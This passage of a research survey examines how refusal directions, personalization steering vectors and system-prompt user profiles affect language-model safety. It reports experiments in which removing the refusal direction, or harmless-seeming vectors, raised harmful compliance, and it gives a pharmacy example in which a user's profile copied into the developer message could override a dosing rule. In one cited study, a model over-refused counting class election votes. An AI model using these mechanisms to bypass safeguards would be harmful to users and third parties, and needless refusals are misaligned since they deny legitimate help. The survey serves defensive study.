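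In six models, the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A classifier trained to recognize safety refusals from activations correctly classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases, but one trained on knowledge refusals correctly classified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases, when guessing would give 50%. This suggests that the knowledge direction contains more that is specific to knowledge refusals.

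### Several directions for the same refusal

Even for harmful requests alone, other directions besides the difference of means can control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for them by optimization and, in every model they tested, found sets of up to five perpendicular vectors. Any mixture of the vectors in a set, with no negative weights, also controlled refusal. They call the set of all such mixtures a concept cone.

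A five-dimensional cone doesn't require five separate scores. A single w can have the same cosine, 1/√5 or about 0.45, with five mutually perpendicular vectors, and pushing along any of them would then change the same score. Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence for separate mechanisms. They found directions that each affected refusal, even though removing one hardly changed how strongly the others appeared in the activations. Removing several together had a greater effect than removing one, which suggests they contribute different things.

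They also found that perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. When they removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. Making a user's vector exactly perpendicular to the refusal direction at one layer therefore does not protect that direction in later layers.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) examines how many directions it takes to control refusal reliably. It defines the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that can both cause and suppress it, beyond which adding more brings little improvement. The experiments tested one, two, three and five directions on Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

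One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and several different directions worked about equally well. This was true even when the prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests, so these two models did not show the protection that Llama 2 had with its system prompt. Refusals unrelated to harm were harder to control. When the prompt told the model to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, even five directions did not control its refusals reliably.

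Part of that contrast may come from how Wang and colleagues computed the directions. For the safety directions they compared harmful and harmless requests, but for the general ones they compared refusals with helpful answers to the same question. They also tested each setting on only 50 requests. Even so, their result agrees with Arditi and colleagues that one direction can be enough to control the refusal of harmful requests, the kind that matters most here, although refusal in general is complicated.

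### Recognizing harm without refusing

The difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions could mix the model's representation of harm with its tendency to refuse. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that separated the two. After an adversarial prompt has stopped a model from refusing a request, its activations can still represent that request as harmful.

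Reblitz-Richardson found a similar separation in OLMo-3. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25% to zero on the test set, while accuracy on moral judgments barely changed (0.73 against 0.75). The model could still tell right from wrong but no longer acted on it by refusing. Refusal and moral judgment were more closely connected in Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.60.

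OLMo's training history may explain this. Its developers released versions from many stages, so Reblitz-Richardson could compare them. The cosine between the chat model's refusal direction and the corresponding direction in the raw model was only 0.155, compared with 0.757 for the representation of moral content. Safety training seems to have added a new and rather thin control to a model that could already recognize harm. If so, a small mechanism doesn't have to overwrite much to undo that control.

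### Do newer models spread refusal more widely?

Refusal in OLMo-3 is spread across many attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each layer's attention. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much each head contributes to the refusal signal. The largest contribution was about 12%, and it took 67 heads to account for 80%. But all these heads write to much the same direction, so a single vector can still cancel the combined signal.

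Refusal can also be spread over more directions. In the Qwen2.5 family, Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger models appear to support cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their activations are wider (5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model). A larger cone isn't necessarily safer, because every direction in it can weaken refusal, which gives a user's vector more ways to do so.

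There is better evidence that refusal is harder to remove cleanly from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that removing one direction increased harmful answers in all four reasoning models tested, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Removing it also typically reduced their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Ordinary testing would probably at least detect a personalization mechanism that had both effects.

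In such models, the decision may also depend on the written reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson found that the content of the reasoning could switch GPT-OSS-20B from refusing to complying or the other way, though this finding comes from only 17 requests. A score computed before the reasoning begins can't fully describe a decision the model makes while reasoning.

All these experiments used models with open weights, because outside researchers can't read or change the activations of closed ones. Whether one direction has as much influence in the largest commercial models is unknown.

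### How much capacity it takes to remove a safeguard

A steering vector is the smallest trained mechanism in the opening table, and its 4,096 numbers are more than enough to point against w. If that direction is already fixed and only the vector's length can change, one number is enough. Arditi and colleagues also showed that a rank-one change to weight matrices can have the same effect as removing the direction, so limiting changes to the lowest possible rank doesn't prevent it. A prefix mostly pulls a layer's output in one direction, which may also be enough. For models like these, a limit on the number of trained parameters can't protect refusals if it still allows a useful steering vector. Limiting the vector's length and its cosine with w would at least restrict the relevant quantities, but the random vectors show that this could still be insufficient.

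But a mechanism that can remove a safeguard isn't necessarily likely to do so. Arditi and colleagues found their direction by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, and a history of blunt messages about rice and taxes contains no such contrast. Training on that history selects a direction that makes answers shorter. Whether this direction also points against w depends on how the model represents brevity and refusal. The size of the mechanism and the harmlessness of the data don't determine that.

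Some ordinary preferences are more likely than others to weaken safety refusals. Suppose a user is tired of hearing "I don't know" and wants a definite answer. Based on Son and colleagues' cosines, a vector pointing directly away from knowledge refusals would also point largely away from safety refusals. At length 20, it would lower a score along the safety direction by 14 to 16, while a drop of just over 3 is enough to make the model comply with the request in the example. The real effect could be weaker, because the calculation uses the layer where the two directions agree most and the overlap is lopsided. Still, the preference doesn't look like a request for harmful answers, and *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors learned from harmless data can make harmful requests look more like harmless ones to the model.

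## Steering vectors that carry a user's preferences

A steering vector for a harmless preference can accidentally point partly opposite the model's refusal direction. Whether it does depends partly on how the developer makes the vector. Some personalization systems compute it from one user's writing, and others use examples of a preference that many users might share.

### From a user's history to a vector

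For the user who likes short, blunt answers, the simplest method starts with texts she has written. The model responds to the same prompts in its own neutral manner, and the developer averages the differences:

style vector = average of (activation for her text − activation for the neutral text)

Both texts respond to the same prompt, so the subtraction removes much of the topic and leaves her style. A related method, the influence vector, compares the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens with and without her history in the prompt, then amplifies the difference. If her history raises the score of "Yes" from 2 to 3, a strength of 0.7 raises it further to 3.7. Despite its name, this method acts after the last layer and does not change the activations.

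Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, object that both methods treat everything a user wrote as equally personal. A film review contains stock phrases that anyone might have used. They therefore score each token in an old text:

Δ = ln P(token | her other texts, the task) − ln P(token | the task)

The task includes details such as the film's title, so a word that follows from the film itself is about equally likely with or without the user's other reviews and scores near zero. If those reviews raise the probability of "gem" from 1% to 3%, it scores ln 3, or about 1.1, just above the threshold Zhao and colleagues used for reviews. Another language model turns the high-scoring tokens into a description of her style, which the system uses to help compute the vector. The method separates the user from the task, but doesn't fully separate her style from her favourite subjects. Someone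 who mentions her dog in every review would probably get a high score for "dog".

Zhao and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 8B and 14B on two tasks, writing film reviews and Reddit posts, with 100 very active users for each task. For every personalized method, the prompt also included two retrieved texts by the user. The table gives METEOR scores, which measure overlap with what the user actually wrote.

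| Method | Reviews, 8B | Reviews, 14B | Posts, 8B | Posts, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.191 | 0.188 | 0.165 | 0.195 |
| Retrieved texts only | 0.209 | 0.218 | 0.191 | 0.222 |
| With style vector | 0.210 | 0.220 | 0.190 | 0.215 |
| With SteerX style vector | 0.214 | 0.219 | 0.194 | 0.215 |
| With influence vector | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.209 | 0.224 |
| With SteerX influence vector | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.209 | 0.233 |

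The style vectors, which do change the activations, added at most 0.005 to the scores from retrieval alone and made the larger model's Reddit posts slightly worse. The best results all came from shifting the token scores. Zhao and colleagues report an average improvement of up to 58% over no personalization, but about four fifths of that comes from one metric, BLEU, which rose from 1.1 to 3.2 on a scale of 100.

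The experiments measured only how closely the output resembled the user's writing, so they don't show how the style vector affects refusals. It might weaken them. A safety-trained model writes the neutral texts, so the vector points away from an assistant's writing and towards a person's. If the assistant's caution is part of that difference, adding the vector will partly remove that caution. This is only a hypothesis, but computing the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction would be a quick first test.

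### A slider for each preference

Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) let users set the strength of a ready-made vector in *Steerable Chatbots*. They defined five scales, such as budget to luxury and touristy to hipster. For each scale, GPT-4o wrote answers that would suit people at either end. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups of answers using a model's activations, and its coefficients became the steering vector v. The steered activation is h + d·v, where h is the original activation and d is the user's setting. All users share v, so a single number, d, represents a user's entire preference for cheap or expensive things.

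Bo and colleagues first tried this on five open models with 1.6 to 9 billion parameters, using 30 questions about subjects such as travel, restaurants and gifts. They judged the answers by their similarity to Yelp reviews, for example reviews of cheap and expensive businesses. The answers shifted in the direction of the setting, and stronger settings shifted them further. Strong settings also damaged the text, so the researchers limited d to a range in which each model still wrote well.

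They also added sentences about the user's preferences to the questions. For preferences about cost, this made a significant difference only in Gemma 2 9B. They chose that model for their user study because people need to be able to change a setting in words.

Fourteen people then used Gemma to choose gifts, trips, restaurants and recipes. They tried three chatbots that set d in different ways: with a slider, from their choices between pairs of sample answers before the conversation, or by inferring it from their reactions. A fourth chatbot had no steering and relied on prompts.

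Participants had rated their own preferences beforehand. These ratings correlated with the chatbot's answers at 0.59 with the paired choices, 0.46 with the slider and 0.26 with the inferred setting, compared with 0.11 for prompts alone. The correlations of 0.26 and 0.11 were not statistically significant. Participants expected the steered chatbots to remember their preferences better, but they were not significantly more satisfied with any of them. Bo and colleagues note that their prompt-only chatbot was a weak baseline because it didn't help people describe what they wanted.

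The paired choices sometimes failed. One participant ended up with a strong budget setting, disliked the suggestions, and had to ask for "reputable or designer options". The participant could see and correct this mistake, but a user who never makes harmful requests would have no chance to notice that a setting had weakened refusals.

The main experiments measured preferences and text quality but included no harmful requests. The limit on d doesn't ensure that the model still refuses them, because a model can write fluently and still refuse less. Under the linear score model, steering shifts the refusal score by d(w·v), which changes sign with d. Unless v is exactly perpendicular to the refusal direction, one end of the slider, "luxury" or "budget", must therefore lower the score. The effect may be far too small to matter, but a developer who tests only one end could miss it.

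### Two harmless goals that weakened refusals

*Steering Externalities* reports the kind of safety test that both of these studies lack. The researchers steered three chat models towards goals a developer might reasonably have: answering more harmless requests and writing valid JSON, a structured format that programs can read. They then sent the models 400 openly harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set, and used a classifier to judge the answers.

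To make the compliance vector, they paired each of 100 harmless instructions with an opening that refuses and one that complies. They then found the main direction in the activations that separates the two kinds of opening, and pointed it towards compliance. To make the JSON vector, they averaged the differences in activations across 400 pairs of questions, such as "List 3 fruits" and "List 3 fruits in JSON format".

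| Model | Harmful answers, unsteered | With compliance vector | With JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 16% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 38.5% | 20% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.25% | 25.5% | 15.5% |

The benefits were mostly smaller than these losses. The compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 9% to 6% in Llama 2, from 2% to 0% in Llama 3 and from 18% to 1% in Gemma. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% in Llama 2, from 63% to 69% in Llama 3 and from 69% to 81% in Gemma. Both vectors also made all three models more vulnerable to attackers who keep rewriting a request until the model answers.

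The compliance result is the largest and the least surprising. The vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, so it should weaken refusals of every kind. Using harmless instructions doesn't prevent this, because the data still contains the contrast between refusing and complying.

The way the researchers chose the vector's strength may have made the effect larger. They looked for a setting at which Llama 3 answered harmless questions well and rarely refused, but they measured refusals on 100 questions from SorryBench, a set of harmful requests. If the paper describes this step correctly, the tuning favoured a model that refuses fewer harmful requests.

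The JSON vector is a better test of the claim that harmless preferences can reduce safety, because none of its data is about refusing. Llama 2 went from no harmful answers to 46 out of 400, which is far too many to be due to chance. The rate of harmful answers rose by 18 percentage points for Llama 3 and about 12 for Gemma. These are serious losses of safety for a vector that acts at a single layer and is meant only to change the format.

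The exact size of these effects is less certain. On SorryBench, the JSON vector lowered refusals by 2 to 15 points according to one judge and by 3 to 5 points according to another. The same two judges put the unsteered Llama 3's refusal rate at 25% and 86%, so at least one of them is unreliable for that model. Unusual formats can also mislead a judge, as single-letter answers did in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' work. A useful control would be to make the same harmful requests without the vector and ask for JSON in the prompt. If that raised the harmful-answer rate as much as the vector did, the problem would be the format itself.

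Newer models may be more robust. When the researchers applied the compliance vector to GPT-OSS-20B, the model's harmful-answer rate rose from 0% to 6%, or three answers out of 50. They couldn't test the JSON vector on this model because the software they used for that vector didn't support it.

A developer, not a user, chose the goals for both vectors, and the data contained no user's history. The JSON result is still relevant to the user who likes blunt answers, because both preferences concern the form of an answer and seem unrelated to harm. It shows that a vector for such a preference can weaken refusals, but not how often this happens.

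### Why the opening words matter

A refusal usually begins with something like "Sorry, I can't", and the researchers think the opening explains much of the effect. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is

P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time, and gives a harmful answer 60% of the time when it doesn't. Its harmful-answer rate is 0.01 × 0.60, or 0.6%. If steering lowers the share of refusing openings to 80%, the harmful-answer rate rises to 12%, even if steering doesn't affect the rest of the answer.

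A formatting vector could suppress a refusal without changing how the model assesses the request, because a JSON answer typically begins with a brace instead of "Sorry". In the examples in *Steering Externalities*, the steered models start with JSON where the original models refuse. A vector for blunt answers would also change the opening, perhaps from "Great question" to "Yes", although a blunt answer could just as easily begin with "No".

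The researchers looked for this pattern by measuring the KL divergence between the steered and original models at each token. They used 125 harmful answers written by Mistral 7B, along with answers to harmless requests. In Llama 3 and Gemma, the divergence was largest over the first few tokens, especially for the harmful answers, and then fell quickly. So the average drift over a long answer could be small even if steering had changed the few tokens that determine whether the model refuses.

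The pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A large KL divergence doesn't mean that the probabilities moved away from refusal. The method also makes the divergence likely to fall at later tokens, because by the tenth token both models are continuing the same harmful text and even the original model has little opportunity to refuse. A more direct test would be to leave the first few tokens unsteered and see whether the refusals return.

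There is another way the JSON vector could interfere with refusal. Unlike ordinary steering, its strength depends on the input. If u is the JSON direction, with length 1, and z is the average component along u when a prompt asks for JSON, then

steered activation = h + (z − u·h)u

Steering sets every activation's component along u to z. If z is 10, steering adds 7 to a component of 3 and 1 to a component of 9. This removes any difference between harmful and harmless requests along u at that layer. If the model had been using this difference to determine whether to refuse, steering would remove part of the information it used.

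The researchers argue that steering makes harmful requests look harmless inside the model, but their main evidence is weak. They used t-SNE, which arranges points from a high-dimensional space on a flat plot so that close neighbours stay together. In a plot for one late layer of Llama 3, they drew a line between harmful and harmless requests. The compliance vector moved 60.8% of the harmful requests across the line, and the JSON vector moved 58.2%.

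t-SNE distorts distances and directions, so a line on the plot doesn't correspond to a decision boundary in the model. The researchers themselves call the plots qualitative. The percentages also fail to match the behaviour. Nearly equal shares of requests crossed the line, but the compliance vector produced almost twice as many harmful answers. Any long vector added to a whole group of points might move them on such a plot, so the comparison needs a random vector of the same length as a control.

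The researchers had found that a linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests with high accuracy using the full activations. Applying the same classifier to the steered activations would have been a better way to measure whether they had really moved to the harmless side. The researchers also describe safety as a linear score that steering shifts by α(w·v), but they report no value for w·v.

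### Vectors for traits and concepts

Some users care more about the model's character than its format, and may want it to be agreeable, for example. A developer can make a vector for such a trait without data from the user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the persona vectors of Chen and colleagues (2025), which need only a description of the trait in ordinary language. An automatic procedure collects activations with and without the trait, subtracts the second group's average from the first's, and selects the layer where steering works best. As the strength of a sycophancy vector increases, the answers can go from mildly agreeable to absurdly flattering. Subtracting the vector suppresses the trait, and developers can also use the vector to monitor whether a model is showing it.

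A vector for one trait can change other behaviour too, and its effect on safety is hard to predict from the trait's name. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested trait vectors made from pairs of multiple-choice answers. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made models give more harmful answers. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made them give fewer, but it also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

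On openly harmful requests, most changes in the harmful-answer rate were below 15 percentage points. The average change in either direction, across all traits and strengths, was 1.5 to 4.2 points, depending on the model. In the paper's lead example, however, a self-awareness vector raised the rate for Qwen2.5 14B from 4% to 42%, an effect that a developer who looked only at the average would miss.

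The researchers then tested whether overlap with the refusal direction could identify the dangerous vectors. For five of the six models, overlap predicted a vector's effect very well (correlations between −0.92 and −0.95), although they measured this with a simple attack. The smallest model showed no such relationship. Overlap can help a developer find a dangerous vector, but removing the overlapping part usually reduced the vector's effect by only 15% to 25%.

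Random vectors give some idea of how much damage steering does regardless of its purpose. Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors twice as long as the average activation made Llama 3.1 8B comply with one harmful request 18% of the time, although under the linear score model they should barely affect refusal. That rate is close to the JSON vector's 20% on Llama 3. The tests of the JSON vector included no random vectors of the same length, so part of its effect may come from disturbing the model rather than from JSON.

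The sparse autoencoder vectors that Korznikov and colleagues tested resemble real preferences more closely. One represents Portuguese and another represents giving a list of options, and a user might want either. Steering towards Portuguese made Llama 3.1 8B answer in Portuguese, but it also made the model comply with a harmful request it had refused. Of 1,000 such vectors, 817 made the model comply with at least one of the 100 harmful requests. Over the full set of requests, these vectors were on average about as harmful as random ones, so having a harmless meaning did not visibly make them safer.

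The experiments also suggest that a short vector in a late layer may be safer, provided it still produces the behaviour the user wants. Concept vectors half as long as the average activation made the model comply with one harmful request 0.2% of the time, while those three quarters as long as the average did so 1% of the time. Random vectors did much less damage in late layers than in early or middle ones.

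### Can a safer vector keep the preference?

A developer could include safety examples in the data used to build the vector. *Steering Externalities* tests a version of this, called STEER-BIND, on Llama 3 8B. The researchers paired 50 harmless instructions with compliant answers and 50 harmful ones with refusals, then extracted a single vector from the mixture.

| Llama 3 8B | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
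|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4% | 2% |
| Compliance vector | 36% | 0% |
| STEER-BIND | 5% | 1% |

STEER-BIND avoided nearly all the damage on direct requests. The unsteered and compliance rates differ slightly from the main experiment's 2% and 38.5%, but the improvement is much too large for that to matter.

It is less clear whether STEER-BIND kept the benefit of fewer refusals of harmless requests. Llama 3 refused only two of the 100 harmless requests before steering, so there was almost nothing to improve, and a difference of one request could easily be chance. STEER-BIND left both rates close to those of the unsteered model, but so would a vector with hardly any effect. Gemma would have been a more informative choice, because the compliance vector reduced its refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%.

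The linear score model also gives a reason to expect a trade-off, because under it a fixed vector that makes the language model refuse fewer harmless requests also makes it refuse fewer harmful ones near the same threshold. A preference for JSON or short answers doesn't require changing the score, so safety-aware data might work better there, but the experiment didn't test any such preference.

Another approach is to repair a vector after making it. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* uses optimization to search for the part of a vector that harms safety, instead of assuming that it lies along the refusal direction. The search has to preserve the intended steering effect and limit refusals of harmless requests. The paper reports that removing the single direction it finds substantially reduces the safety loss, including under kinds of attack not used in the search,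 and only slightly weakens steering toward the preference.

Conditional steering avoids the need for one vector to suit every request. The system first checks the request and adds the vector only if a condition holds:

steered activation = h + g·α·v

Here α is the strength, and g is 1 when the system should steer and 0 when it shouldn't. For the blunt user, g would be 1 for a question about rice and 0 for one about explosives. The system would have to make this check before steering, because the vector might hide the signs of harm that the check relies on.

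Lee and colleagues (2025) developed conditional steering, and *Steering Externalities* uses their procedure to produce its compliance vector. But it applies that vector to every request, so its results are not evidence against conditional steering. It also doesn't measure how much adding a condition would help. Bo and colleagues mention conditional steering as a way to apply preferences, but their three interfaces don't use it.

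Suppose steering raises a model's harmful-answer rate from 2% to 20%, as the JSON vector did in Llama 3, and the check catches 95% of harmful requests. The overall rate would then be 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20%, or 2.9%. This assumes that the model is no more likely to give harmful answers to the requests the check misses than to others. That may well be wrong, because the model may also be less likely to refuse a request that looks harmless enough to pass the check.

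The check can also switch off a preference when a harmless request looks harmful. If the blunt user asks how to kill a weed, she might get the friendly paragraph again. This matters little for one answer, but someone who works in medicine or computer security might lose the preference often. A developer could accept this, or allow only combinations of vectors that have passed a safety test. In either case, the test has to include harmful requests at every strength the user can choose.

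## User profiles in the system prompt

A developer can also describe the user's preference in the system prompt instead of changing the model's activations. The profile is the same for every request, whether the user asks about rice, taxes or explosives. This method adds no vector that could accidentally point against the refusal direction, but the text can still change what the base model refuses.

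### Large capacity with no trained numbers

A profile has no trained parameters, but it has a large capacity because its author can use any wording and the model was trained to follow written instructions. Adding a sentence such as "Answer in Portuguese" or "Assume I know calculus" can make a change that would otherwise need a new steering vector. On OPPU's citation task, text profiles did better than LoRAs.

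The base model is the main limit on what a profile can do. A profile can't change the weights, and its effect on attention has the same limits as a soft prompt's. If the model refuses a request no matter what precedes it, no profile will get an answer. But if the refusal depends on context, a profile can affect it. For instance, a model may reasonably discuss drug doses with someone who says she is a nurse, and it usually can't check whether she is.

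Products also limit a profile's length. In ChatGPT, the profile is called custom instructions, which the user writes once and which apply to all her chats. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, users on the free and cheapest plans can save up to 1,500 characters and others up to 5,000. At about four characters per token, that is 375 or 1,250 tokens. These limits exclude long documents, but they probably rule out few behaviours, since the prompts in *What's the Magic Word?* had at most ten tokens.

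### Who outranks whom

The remaining limit is how a model ranks instructions from different sources. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, defines the following levels.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What overrides them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | the Model Spec | nothing |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in system messages | root rules |
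| Developer | the maker of an application, plus some defaults | any higher level |
| User | the person typing, plus some defaults | any higher level |
| Guideline | defaults in the Model Spec | even an implicit cue from the user or developer |
| No authority | quoted text, tool results, the model's earlier answers | the model ignores them unless a higher level gives them authority |

OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages and calls an outside developer's system prompt a developer message. That message still ranks above anything the user types.

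An instruction has the authority of the message that contains it, so a user's words gain the system prompt's authority when software copies them there. Suppose a pharmacy's system prompt forbids its chatbot to recommend doses, and the software adds each user's self-description from the sign-up form to the end of that prompt. One user writes, "I like blunt answers, and I'm a nurse, so tell me doses."

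If she typed this into the chat, it would have user authority, and the pharmacy's rule would override it. In the developer message it has the same authority as the rule, and under the Model Spec a later instruction overrides an earlier one at the same level, so her sentence could cancel the rule. The model is also supposed to consider what the developer intended, so it might recognize the sentence as a user's. But placing the sentence in the developer message removes the clearest sign that she wrote it, and may also make it look as if the pharmacy has verified her claim to be a nurse.

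Copying a user's profile into the system prompt can also work against her. If her profile lists a preference for short answers and she later asks for a detailed explanation, the new request should take precedence when both have user authority. But if the profile has developer authority, the old preference formally outranks the new request.

A developer can avoid most of this by putting the profile in a user message, or by quoting it. Quoted text has no authority of its own, but the developer can, for example, tell the model to follow only the quoted preferences about tone and length. Automatically written profiles need the same precaution, because the software might copy an instruction from an email that the user pasted into a chat.

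Even a badly placed profile ranks below the root and system rules, so under the Model Spec it can't authorize help with a bomb. But the model learned this ranking in training. The same weights process every message, and no separate component blocks low-ranking instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the spec a "north star" and presents tests of how well models follow it.

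### What ChatGPT users can change

ChatGPT offers ready-made styles as well as free text. OpenAI lists a default personality and six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. The blunt user would probably choose Efficient, which gives direct answers without extra words. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes further settings for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji. Custom instructions also cover what ChatGPT should know about the user.

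In ChatGPT, a saved memory that the user prefers serious answers can override a playful personality setting, and so can an instruction during a conversation. The setting also doesn't fully control what ChatGPT writes on request, such as an email or code, where the style should follow the task.

OpenAI states that changing ChatGPT's personality doesn't change the safety rules it follows. The Model Spec makes a broader promise about OpenAI's own consumer products, that personalization should never override anything above the guideline level. Users can override guidelines implicitly. For example, asking the model to talk like a pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI also says that a user who asks for a roast should generally get one, despite a low-ranking policy against abuse, while a hard rule should prevent the model from helping a user make a bomb. In December 2025, OpenAI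 added principles for users aged 13 to 17.

It is less clear how the promise applies to user-level defaults, because users may override those by asking explicitly, and a custom instruction is both an explicit request and a form of personalization. OpenAI also encourages outside developers to keep the promise but doesn't require them to, so a profile in their applications may have more influence than the same text in ChatGPT.

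Even with a promise that the rules stay the same, someone still has to measure how often the model follows them by comparing its answers to harmful requests with and without the profile.

### What a stated identity did to older models

In an early study, *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) tested how a very short user profile affects a model's safety and usefulness. They used the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant. I am [identity]." with 31 identities, such as a minor, a Muslim or a Democrat, on models that included Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mixtral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They measured safety as the percentage of unsafe requests that did not get a harmful answer, as judged by a classifier, and usefulness as accuracy on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

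The exact wording of the prompt affected whether GPT-3.5 took the stated identity as its own. In checks made before any test questions, it did so 77% of the time when the prompt contained only "I am [identity]", and never when "You are a helpful assistant" came first.

The effect of an identity varied by model. Every identity made GPT-3.5 safer but less accurate on general knowledge, while GPT-4o became more accurate. Most identities made Llama 2 70B slightly safer. Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral lost accuracy. Across models, "a minor" typically raised safety, and "a non-binary person" tended to lower it.

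Some of the added safety may come from models refusing more requests in general. When told that the user was a minor, Llama 3 8B refused to count the votes in a class election and cited age restrictions on elections. When Vijjini and colleagues combined two to ten identities in a single profile, safety rose and accuracy fell gradually as the number of identities increased, which fits this explanation.

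Bare facts about the user therefore did not make these models less safe in general, but adding an instruction could make them much less safe. One version of the prompt described the user to Llama 3.1 8B and then added, "You must tailor your responses to align with my background and experiences." The safety score (the share of answers that were not harmful) was then 85% for a Caucasian user and 62% for a Hispanic one. The instruction doesn't mention safety, and many developers would consider it harmless.

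To compare prompts, Vijjini and colleagues summarized the differences between identities in a personalization bias score. If s is the safety score for one identity, m is its accuracy, and s̄ and m̄ are the averages over all identities, then

PB = √( average over identities of [ (s − s̄)² + (m − m̄)² ] )

The score is zero if every identity gets the same results. Random variation between runs also raises it, so a small positive score doesn't necessarily mean that identity had any effect.

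Each of four defensive sentences, added to the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, lowered the score from 3.53. The best one, which told the model that its reasoning and safety should not depend on the user's identity, lowered it to 1.84, and the other three lowered it to between 1.89 and 2.09. However, the paper elsewhere gives a score of only 1.98 for the same model on the same tests without any defence. Compared with that figure, the best defence hardly helped, and two of the four made the differences slightly larger.

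The defences also reduced accuracy while raising safety only slightly, and they made the model worse at remembering who the user was. It identified the user correctly in 92% of checks with the original prompt, but in only 25% to 71% with the defences. A defence that works by making the model ignore the profile removes the personalization along with the bias.

### Profiles in newer models

All those models are now at least two years old. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested fuller profiles on 13 models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each profile covers ten attributes, among them age, profession, income, mental health and a stated preference. The models answered with no user data, with the profile, with notes retrieved from invented earlier conversations, or with both the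 profile and the notes. The notes were related to the question but didn't help answer it.

Three scores from 0 to 100 measure unwanted change, with higher scores meaning less of it. For factual questions, a judge model checked whether the answer brought in irrelevant personal details. For open questions, such as how to earn extra income, the score is the percentage of the options useful to that user that appeared in the answer. For questions about thinkers and schools of thought, the judge checked whether the answer leaned towards the user's stated preference.

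| Average over 13 models | No user data | Profile | Retrieved notes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No irrelevant personal details | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Useful options included | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Neutral despite the user's preference | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

The profile alone caused most of the change. In one example, a model explained gross domestic product to a retired police officer by comparing it with crime statistics. For extra income, the models steered women towards selling crafts and steered people in poor health away from consulting. When a user who liked pragmatism asked about Hegel, GPT-5.4 explicitly judged the philosopher from a pragmatic point of view and called his reputation inflated.

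Reversing the preference stated in the profile made 94.8% of the answers lean the opposite way. The profile has no trained parameters, yet changing a few words in it reversed the model's evaluation, which is strong evidence against using parameter count to predict drift. Adding a profile lowered accuracy on standard maths, common-sense and knowledge questions by at most 4.3%, so a developer who tested only accuracy would have missed most of the change.

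Not all of this drift is harmful. The blunt user asked for short answers, and a shorter answer includes fewer options. When people rated the answers from 1 to 5 for usefulness, the average rose with a profile from 3.1 to 3.4 on the factual questions and from 3.9 to 4.1 on the questions that tested neutrality. It fell slightly, from 4.6 to 4.5, on the open questions. Users may like an answer that flatters their opinions, though, so a high rating doesn't show that the answer was balanced.

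The scores for individual models are less reliable than the overall pattern. With both a profile and notes, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.1 for avoiding irrelevant details in the main results but only 20.0 in a later check that nominally used the same setting. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 15.6 to 51.0. Differences this large make the paper's ranking a poor basis for choosing a model.

Wang and colleagues also had five models consider whether they needed the user data before answering. This mostly stopped the models from including irrelevant details, and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 15.6 to 91.0 on that measure. It helped much less with the other two problems, in which the profile can shape an answer without being mentioned. GPT-5.4-mini still included only 45.4% of the useful options, compared with 86.5% without user data, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 34.0 for neutrality, compared with 99.8.

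The study included no harmful requests, so it is evidence of drift but not of safety erosion. It put the profile beside the question in the user's message, while Vijjini and colleagues put it in the system prompt. Neither study tested the same profile in both places, so neither shows how much its position matters.

### Readable, removable and testable

A profile's main practical advantage is that people can read it. A reviewer would notice "Never refuse me" in a profile but could not spot its equivalent in 4,096 numbers. However, the same reviewer would probably have approved the request to "align with my background".

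Users who dislike the result can also edit the profile in a minute without retraining the model. Each edit creates a combination of model and text that nobody has tested, though. A company could test all seven ChatGPT personalities on thousands of harmful requests before releasing them, but it can't do the same for every custom instruction users might write.

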